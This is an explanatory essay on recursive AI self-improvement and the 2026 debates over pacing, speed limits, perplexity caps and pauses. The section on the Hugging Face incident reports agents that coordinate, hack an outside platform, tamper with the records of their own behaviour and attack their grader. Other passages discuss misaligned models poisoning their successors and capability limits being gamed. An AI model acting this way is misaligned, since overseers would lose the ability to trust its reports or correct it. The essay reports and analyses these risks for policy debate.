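# Recursive AI self-improvement: what it means, and whether to slow it down or open it up

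## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then speed up the next round of improvement. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good believed that human survival depended on building such a machine early. But in a passage quoted in Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity*, he said it would be the last invention people need ever make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

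Good's machine starts out above human level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, later gave the name "seed AI" to a more modest starting point. LessWrong's *Seed AI* describes it as an artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as a human across most mental work) that begins recursive self-improvement by rewriting its own source code. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) recounts that, for Yudkowsky, the improvement had to expand the system's capacity to improve. A chess program that gets better at chess doesn't meet this requirement, but a program that gets better at writing AI programs might.

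### How AI enters the building of a model

AI improvement today comes from a company's whole development process, in which one generation of models helps the staff make the next. Today's leading models do not edit themselves as a seed AI would. A large language model consists mostly of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, set during a long training process. Nobody knows how to read those numbers and choose which ones to change to make the model smarter. The companies that matter most here are the frontier labs, whose models are among the most capable in existence.

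The process begins with someone choosing what to try, such as a new arrangement of the network or a new kind of training exercise. AI can suggest hypotheses and next steps, but in June 2026 this was still its weakest contribution. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of how it uses its own Claude models, reports large gaps between Claude and skilled humans in choosing goals. A good idea helps in every later round. For example, if a new algorithm reaches the same performance with half the computing power (or "compute"), a company can train its next model as if it had twice as many chips.

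The next step is writing the code, which was the first part of the process that AI took over. By May 2026, Claude was writing most of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. This work includes the training programs, the tools for spreading a calculation over thousands of chips, and the software that staff use to inspect results, all of which carry over to the development of the next model.

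Labs try most ideas on small models before risking a large training run. AI agents, meaning models that can run programs and act on the results over many steps, can launch these experiments, read the measurements and try again. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it, and repeats. Faster experiments let a lab test more ideas with the same chips, and some of those ideas speed up the next round of experiments. The speedup is limited because even an agent that thinks at a hundred times human speed has to wait for each experiment to finish.

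Models can also help prepare training data. They can write the code that filters web text, and they can produce new material, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. The feedback is direct because one generation's output is used to train the next.

During training, the model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Then usually comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever produced the successful attempts. AI can set the tasks, grade the attempts and keep the training systems running. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the cluster, and Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag responsible. It finished two to three days of work in about two hours. A repair like that doesn't make any model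 more capable, but it gives the lab's staff more time to work on the next one.

Labs use evaluation to decide which changes to keep. Models can write tests, grade answers and review code, and Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes to its codebase. Mistakes in evaluation do a kind of harm that mistakes at other stages do not. If the grader gives higher scores to answers that only look right, the lab will keep the changes that produce them, and the next model, which may do the grading itself, will have the same fault.

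Once the new model passes its tests, it takes over its predecessor's jobs at every stage and the loop begins again. The steps that have not sped up limit how much faster the next loop can run, a rule engineers call Amdahl's law. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human review became the new bottleneck as Claude produced more code.

### Code, data, cooperation and chips

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind study how AI might pass from human-level intelligence to superintelligence. They classify recursive self-improvement by what improves rather than by stage of work, describing three mechanisms and comparing each with a way in which humans became more capable.

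The narrowest mechanism of recursive self-improvement is better code and designs, which Genewein and colleagues liken to genetic evolution. These determine what a system could achieve with ideal data and how efficiently it turns compute into ability. In AlphaEvolve, for example, a language model proposes programs and an automatic evaluator keeps the best. It found faster ways to multiply matrices, the operation on which AI chips spend most of their time, so gains there make later models cheaper to train. Because developers can rewrite an AI system's code in an afternoon, while human genes change slowly, Genewein and colleagues suspect that this mechanism could matter far more for AI than genetic evolution has for people since the first *Homo sapiens*.

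Better data corresponds to culture. People today are more capable than their distant ancestors largely because they inherit books, tools and methods, and a model can likewise benefit from anything an earlier model worked out and saved. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, is the clearest example. It reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by learning from games against itself, with no change to its basic design. A lab can do something similar with language models by letting a model reason at length about a hard problem, keeping the good answers, and training the next model to produce them with less reasoning. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

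The remaining mechanism is cooperation among many agents. Division of labour frees resources, and the group spends them on more agents or finer specialisation, which frees more. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to farm and hunt for his food, even with plenty of books. They are unsure how much this mechanism will matter for AI. Groups of agents today gain mainly from working in parallel, and their "specialists" are often copies of one model with different instructions.

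Chip design falls under code and designs in this scheme, but improvements to chips take longer to put into use. AI already helps lay out circuits, and AlphaEvolve has improved circuits in production chips. A better chip speeds up every model that runs on it, including the models that will help design its replacement. But a factory has to make the chip and a data centre has to install it, whereas a lab can adopt a better training algorithm the week it is found. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect manufacturing to dampen the loop, however fast the design work is.

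### Who counts as doing it

People often mean different things by recursive self-improvement (RSI), and whether it has already begun can depend on the definition.

Anthropic's June account defines RSI as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and the company concluded, "We are not there yet." Genewein and colleagues define RSI much more broadly, as any process in which AI helps with its own research and development, producing better systems that help more. They consider weak loops of this kind "arguably already at play". OpenAI seems to have had an intermediate definition in mind when it reported "early signs" of RSI in its current systems, a remark that DeepLearning.AI's *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes in a survey of reactions to Anthropic's account.

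Anthropic's case shows how much the choice of definition matters. In September 2026, three months after the June account described RSI as "not there yet", the company's chief executive called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei (2026) defined RSI as AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and wrote that it was "starting to happen" across the industry, including at Anthropic. He believed that progress had sped up over the summer, so some of the change may reflect events. But his evidence for Anthropic was a link to the June account, so the same facts counted as RSI under his definition but not under the June one.

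In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) quotes a passage from November in which Amodei addressed the ambiguity. Amodei now described RSI as "a broad spectrum of activities". At one end are things AI companies have done for years, such as using models to write data-filtering code or to speed up the arithmetic on their chips. At the other is "full RSI", in which a model builds its successor and the successor builds another, with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon.

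The spectrum is the most useful of these definitions because people who use it have to say which part of it they mean. A law against RSI in the broad sense would forbid a programmer at an AI company from accepting a model's bug fix, while a law against only full RSI would still allow a lab where AI did nearly everything and a single researcher approved the results.

There is also disagreement about what has to improve. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts self-improving software into types. As Zhang and colleagues summarise the scheme, the lowest level is software that only alters its own code, as some computer viruses do. "Weak" RSI makes a system perform better within a fixed method, while "strong" RSI improves the method of improvement itself. Zhang and colleagues place virtually all current self-improving language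 models in the weak class and find no deployed system that has convincingly reached the strong one. But they are judging individual systems, and the classification looks less clear for a whole lab. If last year's model helped find a training method that made this year's model a better researcher, then the lab's means of improvement has itself improved.

### What the "self" refers to

A recent objection to the word "self" concerns where to draw the boundary of the system. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that every self-improvement loop needs a signal that separates better from worse, and something to generate that signal and revise it when it stops being useful. Computers can automatically check many answers in code and mathematics, and Salvaggio credits much of the recent progress to training on such tasks. No comparable check exists for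 choosing a research direction. Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone placed in front of its own loudspeaker, where the sound feeds back until only noise remains.

He supports this with an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind papers that other scientists had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but no access to the papers. Those scientists then graded the agents' research. The agents managed the engineering, but they did badly at deciding what evidence would settle a question and kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed.

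Genewein and colleagues use "self" in a purely structural sense, to mean that the process acts on itself, and they would accept "auto-improvement" as a substitute. No single program has to examine and rewrite itself. The system that improves can be the entire arrangement of models, chips, code and staff. Using an outside signal is consistent with this definition, because the people and tests that supply the signal are part of the arrangement.

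That answers the philosophical question but not the practical one of who supplies the judgement. If people do, the loop can run only as fast as they can judge. If AI does, someone needs good reason to trust its judgement. Genewein and colleagues concede that a lack of feedback that scales as fast as the systems do is among the most likely reasons for RSI to stall, and they call the problem unsolved.

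### Improvement without an explosion

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical outcome of RSI in which each round of improvement comes faster than the last and capability rises very quickly. RSI does not guarantee an explosion, although Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. If each round adds half as much capability as the round before, the loop can run forever without the total gain ever reaching twice the gain of the first round.

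Hall, who analysed self-improving AI in the 2000s, argued that if humans can eventually build an AI that is their equal, that AI could build another of the same level. It does not follow that either AI could go on to build something better without limit.

*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a talk summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several obstacles that could hold back even fully automated AI research: good ideas may get harder to find, each new model may have to be retrained from scratch, and the experiments that reveal better algorithms may need too much compute. The talk presents none of these as decisive and leaves open a real possibility of much faster progress. Whether the gains would grow or shrink from one round of improvement to the next is an empirical question, which economists and AI forecasters have built growth models to study.

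Whether AI development counts as full RSI depends on who does the work, whereas "explosion" refers to how fast the results arrive. Anthropic describes one future in which AI automates much of development and the gains compound even though people still set directions and judge results. It describes another in which AI builds its own successors and the pace depends on compute. Even then, Anthropic expects much of the world to change no faster than before, because an AI, however intelligent, can't learn in a month what a drug does over decades of use.

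### Kinds of access

So far the actors have been the labs. Who else could take part depends on what kind of access they have to the models.

Most people use frontier models through a company's service. They send requests to the company's computers and receive answers, but they don't receive the model's parameters. The company can log requests, refuse some of them, and cut a customer off. Customers can still do a good deal of AI research this way, such as having the model write training code for a smaller model, but they can alter the model itself only in ways the company offers.

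The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately, train it further and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A fully open model also comes with its training code and data, so outsiders can study how it was made, repeat the process or change it. This brings them much closer to what a lab's own researchers can do. They still have to supply their own compute, and a single graphics card is not enough to train a frontier model, even with the complete recipe.

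Lab employees also have the advantage of often working with a model before the public does. Anthropic's chart of its engineers' output, for example, marks when Claude Mythos Preview became available internally and, later, when it was released. During such a gap, employees can already be using the newest model to help build its successor while everyone else uses an older one.

Governments can also change who has access. In mid-2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Such an order determines who may use the models but doesn't stop the company from training better ones.

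### How fast, and for whom

Arguments about recursive self-improvement tend to conflate how fast frontier AI should advance with who should be able to use it.

Opinions differ widely on how fast AI should advance. *RSI Is the New AGI* calls for regulating dangerous applications and improving the underlying technology "as quickly as possible". Amodei wants pacing, a deliberate limit on how fast frontier capabilities grow, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, also supports pacing, although he writes from the side that normally argues for speed. His motto is "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

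Opinions on access range just as widely, from keeping the strongest models inside a few supervised companies to publishing weights, code and data for everyone. A view on speed does not commit anyone to a view on access, so there are four basic combinations. Someone who fears both runaway systems and hostile users may want slow progress and restricted access. Amodei's programme leans that way, since it pairs pacing with continued export controls on China. Someone who mainly worries about a rival state may want restricted access and the fastest possible progress at home. Someone who trusts wide competition and distrusts large companies may want fast progress and open models. It is also coherent to want the frontier to slow down while existing models spread as widely as possible, so that the public and independent researchers can catch up with the labs.

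## The case for slowing AI's work on its own successors

Most advocates of pacing expect AI to do a great deal of good. Amodei, for one, believes it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But they worry that AI companies may learn to make models more capable much faster than anyone learns to make them safe, and that the gap will widen once models do most of the research.

### Research at two speeds

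*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets out this worry most fully. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of neural networks, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark. Olson (2026) reported on the same paper for Axios that September, in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*.

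Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at AI research and cost about as much to run as it does now, a single frontier company's compute could support the equivalent of at least a million top researchers, and probably several million. Frontier companies today employ thousands. The size of the speedup is uncertain, but they suggest considering the reverse case, in which cutting the number of researchers to a tenth of today's would probably slow AI progress dramatically.

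Chan and colleagues accept that the same workforce might also do safety research, and they think attack and defence could speed up together in cybersecurity. In other areas, protection depends on slower processes, including legislation. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject it into one person at a time.

Checking whether results are right may not speed up much, even in safety research done entirely on computers. Chan and colleagues consider using AI to reliably oversee other AI an unsolved problem. If people do the checking instead, they need to understand the research, and people who no longer take part in it lose both the opportunity and the expertise to notice what has gone wrong. A million AI researchers might therefore propose many ways to make models safe without making anyone much surer which of them work.

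### Faults that pass to the next model

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A slightly misaligned model can do limited damage if it only answers questions, but if it writes training data, sets tasks and grades answers for its successor, it can also pass on its fault. Chan and colleagues warn that without enough oversight, misaligned systems could "poison" the development of later ones. This could happen by accident, for example if a grader rewarded answers that only looked right, or deliberately, if a model trained its successors to share its aims.

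Small losses can add up over generations of models. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation keeps 98 percent of what its developers intended. Hardly anyone would notice the loss after one round, but after twenty about a third would be gone. People have a fair chance of finding and correcting the fault if generations are a year apart, but a much smaller chance if they are weeks apart and the models do most of the testing.

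Faults don't have to build up like this. A lab can fix the errors it finds, and a better model may be better at finding them, so each generation could have fewer faults than the last. That depends on whether inspection removes faults faster than training adds them. Chan and colleagues cite no case of a model that has poisoned its successor, so this part of the argument rests on reasoning about how labs build models, and experiments would be useful.

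### The Hugging Face incident

The evidence is firmer that today's agents can act together against their operators' wishes. In July 2026 OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tasks that they were each supposed to do in isolation. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated, hacked into Hugging Face (a platform where developers share AI models) and tried to tamper with the records of their own behaviour.

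Amodei says this incident was one of two things that convinced him to call for pacing. The other was his impression that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer because AI was helping to build it. He writes that during the incident the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. He grants that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he fears a swarm that is equally misaligned and more capable. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

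That last part is a forecast, and Amodei doesn't say how he got the figures. The misbehaviour, though, seems to extend beyond one company. Amodei says that milder incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic, and Olson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of these caused no known real-world harm.

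Labs now use agents to run experiments and grade results. Although the agents in the Hugging Face incident were not building a new model, an agent that will attack its own grader is a poor choice to grade its successor.

### What the extra time is for

When an open letter called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought the idea "made little sense" because nobody could say what they would do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking, so slowing down to study their alignment risks would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

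He thinks the situation has completely changed, because researchers now have models that misbehave in these ways and can study why. He believes that if slowing down gave labs even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and they spent it on alignment, the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall a great deal. The public would also have more time to decide how it wants people to use the technology.

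This argument depends on there being a period when models are capable enough for us to learn from their failures but still weak enough for us to survive them. Amodei thinks we are in that period now and, at the present rate, will leave it before we have learned much. He could be wrong about how much we would learn in a year or two. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping on safety research, which is one reason he favours a pause. Lessons from today's models might also not apply to much smarter ones.

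### Three steps in September

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that labs keep training models but take adequate time to align and safeguard them, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. He described three steps, which need not come strictly in order.

The step he could take alone was to embed evaluators. Each frontier company would give a team from an outside organisation ongoing access much like an employee's. The team would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. There is a precedent in banking, where supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Without an arrangement like this, nobody outside a lab could tell whether it was keeping a promise to go slowly. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and planned to bring in evaluators from several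 organisations. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it promised them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. It had begun working with them by November.

Next, Amodei wanted frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of the agreements that would help most are legally difficult for competing companies to make, so this step needs government support. Finally, he wanted democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

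Others at Anthropic had already gone further than Amodei, whose plan does not include a pause. In the company's June account of how AI builds AI, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued for a globally coordinated agreement to temporarily pause, or at least slow, new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE.

### Five principles in November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The five principles are:

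1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test the models. The government can block a release, and can also block internal training or use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
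4. A "speed limit" keeps a much more capable model away from work on its successors for a fixed time.
5. Capability thresholds prevent a company from training or deploying stronger models until its safety and security have improved to match.

The references to internal use matter because self-improvement happens before release. A rule that covers only products on sale would let a lab use a dangerous model for months to build a more dangerous one. Chan and colleagues point out that a lab could substantially automate its research without anyone outside noticing.

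Amodei also wants federal law to set minimum standards that states can add to, and AI companies to stay liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed every regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points, but thinks Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that the right choices can make the risks very small.

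This programme was tougher than the one people had come to associate with Anthropic in Washington. Six weeks earlier, *Politico* had published a leaked draft bill that the company was circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026) judged in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft arguably made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

A government could also misuse a power to block models. Chan and colleagues, who favour developing ways to constrain automated research, warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow down every company except a favoured one. Amodei would guard against this with a well-defined administrative process that avoids arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He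 would still rather have the government make those calls than the companies.

### How a waiting period works

Most of the November principles resemble rules in other industries. Only the speed limit directly targets recursive self-improvement, and Parekh believes Amodei is the first head of a frontier lab to propose one.

Suppose a lab finishes training a model that is significantly more capable than any before it. Normally its researchers would immediately use the model to help develop the next one. Under the proposed law, the lab could not use it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days after training. People and older models would continue the research in the meantime, and staff and evaluators could look for faults in the new model before it influenced a successor. The responsible agency could extend the wait substantially.

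The effect would be strongest if a model could build its successor overnight. The successor would still have to wait 60 days before starting on the next one, which allows at most about six generations a year, or four with a 90-day wait. Each generation could still be a large jump, but people would have guaranteed time to examine it.

Someone has to decide what counts as "significantly greater" capability. A lab that improved its model slightly every week might never start the clock, unless the rule added the small steps together. Someone also has to separate capabilities research from other work, but a model that repairs a broken training cluster speeds up both the lab's safety experiments and the development of its next frontier model.

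For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, describes the measure as an experiment. The wait could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Häggström, who thinks development has to stop altogether, wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the inadequacy of 14 days nearly left him speechless.

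### What the delays amount to

The AI Futures Project has tried to quantify this with a forecasting model that simulates the automation of AI research with and without a given policy. Lifland reports how much each policy delays two milestones: an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and so fully automates the field, and an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
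|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The delay grows between the milestones, probably because a fixed wait slows research more when models are improving quickly. If progress is slow, a two-month-old model is nearly as good a research assistant as the newest one, but late in an intelligence explosion it would be badly out of date.

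These figures are medians of wide distributions from a simulation of something that has never happened. The estimate for 60 to 90 days assumes the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The estimate for 14 days assumes the wait stays in force throughout the takeoff, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. A law that arrived later or exempted small upgrades would presumably have less effect.

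Even on these assumptions, the proposed law falls well short of what Amodei asked for in September. He wanted an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive, and a wait of 60 to 90 days adds a few months. The rest would have to come from the agency's power to lengthen the wait and from the capability thresholds. Lifland likes waiting periods but recommends a longer one. He would also rely more on limiting the compute companies may use for AI research than on thresholds that require someone to judge whether safety has kept up.

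Anthropic also postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January at the earliest. The delay of at least six weeks is meant to help it protect its model weights better and improve alignment. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision. The AI Futures Project estimates that this pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is so small because research continues during the delay. Anthropic will have better algorithms when the training run starts, so the resulting model should be better than the one it would have trained in November.

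Parekh reports that Amodei considers six weeks a lot in a race where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Both assessments can be right, because Anthropic may be giving up a real part of its commercial lead while hardly delaying the arrival of dangerous AI. That is a fair argument for binding every lab at once.

The delay came with other measures that the forecast does not cover. Dozens of technical staff had already moved from capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others were now doing the same. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. If the staff moves produce better safety research, they could matter more than the 2 to 3 days.

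### Limits on capability itself

A waiting period restricts what a lab does with a model it already has. On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed restricting how capable models become by limiting how far superintelligence may exceed people.

Labs could raise the limits as safety techniques improved and people became more capable, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. Misalignment is not the only reason for the limits. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman as saying that even a perfectly aligned AI might escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, and that they would rather never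 build superintelligence than surrender control over humanity's future.

To measure a limit on capability, they point to perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed earlier that month. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Before each token (a word or part of a word), the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, the loss is the average of −log p over the whole text, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Because lower perplexity means better prediction, a limit on capability would be a minimum allowed perplexity.

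Pachocki proposes that developers commit to keeping their models above a shared perplexity floor until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, who prefers this measure to a limit on compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A lab that learns to train the same model with half the chips could stay within a compute limit, but the model's perplexity would still reveal its capability.

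Pachocki also published the scores of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This gave people who already feared that capability was advancing faster than safety a reason to act quickly.

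### What perplexity leaves out

Anthropic's chief science officer replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He agrees with the aim and writes that labs must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he argues that basing a limit on loss has drawbacks that a complete pacing system would have to make up for.

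Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, before reinforcement learning has taught it to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with roughly the same loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A perplexity limit would have treated the two models the same. It would also encourage labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

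Ivanov tries to measure this gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, capability scores still rose about 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov doesn't assume, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. That would still have a much larger effect than postponing one training run.

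A lab could also game the measure, sometimes easily. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to every Z in the test text, so its perplexity would be infinite, the worst possible score. An auditor would catch that trick at once. To catch subtler ones, auditors would have to be able to read the training code and try to draw out abilities that a company has hidden. In some cases it may be unclear whether a change to the training method counts as cheating.

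Larsen and colleagues worry more about what they call overhang, the build-up of better training methods that researchers find but cannot use while the limit holds. If the limit is relaxed, or a company breaks it, those methods can all go into the next model at once, and capability may jump back towards its old trend. Someone could also steal the methods in the meantime. Waiting periods have a similar weakness, because more capable models pile up unused. Larsen and colleagues also find it plausible that further training could already turn one of today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then get around a perplexity limit by improving AI in other ways.

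They support the proposal anyway, since even a temporary delay gains time and a crude standard can improve. They also want it to restrict the build-up of unused algorithms and to name an adjudicator, which Pachocki did not do. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) reads the proposal as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That reading has some force, because the proposed floor has no number and nobody to enforce it, so it does not yet bind anyone.

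### The SAFE AI Act

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider making continued development conditional on adequate safety measures, or limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period. On 19 November 2026, US Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, which would create federal safety requirements for frontier AI. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks and incident reports, civil penalties, and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. States could set stronger rules.

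When the outline came out, the bill was still to come, and its sponsors were asking experts to comment on the text. They may not have long, because Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate in their paper that by mid-2028 AI will be able to carry out AI research projects that now take people months.

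## The case for stopping or banning it

Some people who share Amodei's fears think slowing down is not enough. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) on 18 November, just before Anthropic's shares started trading. The institute argues that the race for RSI will quickly create systems nobody can control. Its president, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, wants Anthropic to "immediately stop the drive for RSI" and to push for a law that makes its competitors stop too.

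Aguirre worries mostly about speed. He points out in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) that AI works much faster than people, so research speeds up as AI does more of it. He calls fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

Aguirre and the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, also signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which went online the same day. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. Constantin (2026) says in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and the founder of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt. They also include Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging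 Face, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible.

Verdon could sign the statement because it calls on readers to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power" without calling for a ban or even a pause. The long list of signatories therefore shows how widely people distrust Anthropic, but it is weak evidence of how many signatories want to stop RSI.

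The charge of hypocrisy matters more as evidence about voluntary promises than as evidence that RSI is dangerous, which it doesn't show. The Center for AI Safety says that in February Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause on its own if necessary. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic says in its share-offering document that it may soon meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration by AI. If the lab that warns most loudly about RSI relaxes its pledges as RSI gets closer, it would be unwise to rely on other labs' pledges. Amodei also wants binding law, so he and Aguirre disagree mainly about whether the law should slow this research or stop it.

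### Why pause before there is a treaty

In setting out the AI Futures Project's case for a pause, Lifland argues that safety requires many years of slowdown. The United States is nowhere near far enough ahead of China to slow down alone for that long. If it did, Chinese companies would overtake American ones and could build the dangerous systems instead, so an international agreement is probably necessary.

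In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They thought that if both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

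The AI Futures Project nevertheless wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, before any agreement exists. The pause would allow time to negotiate and would show China that the US is serious. A government that calls AI a threat to everyone's survival while its own companies race ahead would have trouble persuading a rival to stop.

But a pause by one side also uses up its lead. If the lead is six months and China keeps going at full speed, three months of talks would halve it. The plan is therefore a bet that an early show of restraint makes a deal much more likely.

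The project's Plan B applies if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless. The US would then resume development, but as slowly as it could without losing to China, and would try to slow China down to gain more time.

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project describes its preferred outcome, in which action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents this scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers", but that people have to avoid the risks if they want to benefit from the growth.

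### Capping the compute for AI research

Lifland favours slowing research at home by capping the compute that companies use for AI research and development. The cap would cover training runs, experiments on small models and the AI agents that do research. Companies could still use other chips to serve customers with the models they already have.

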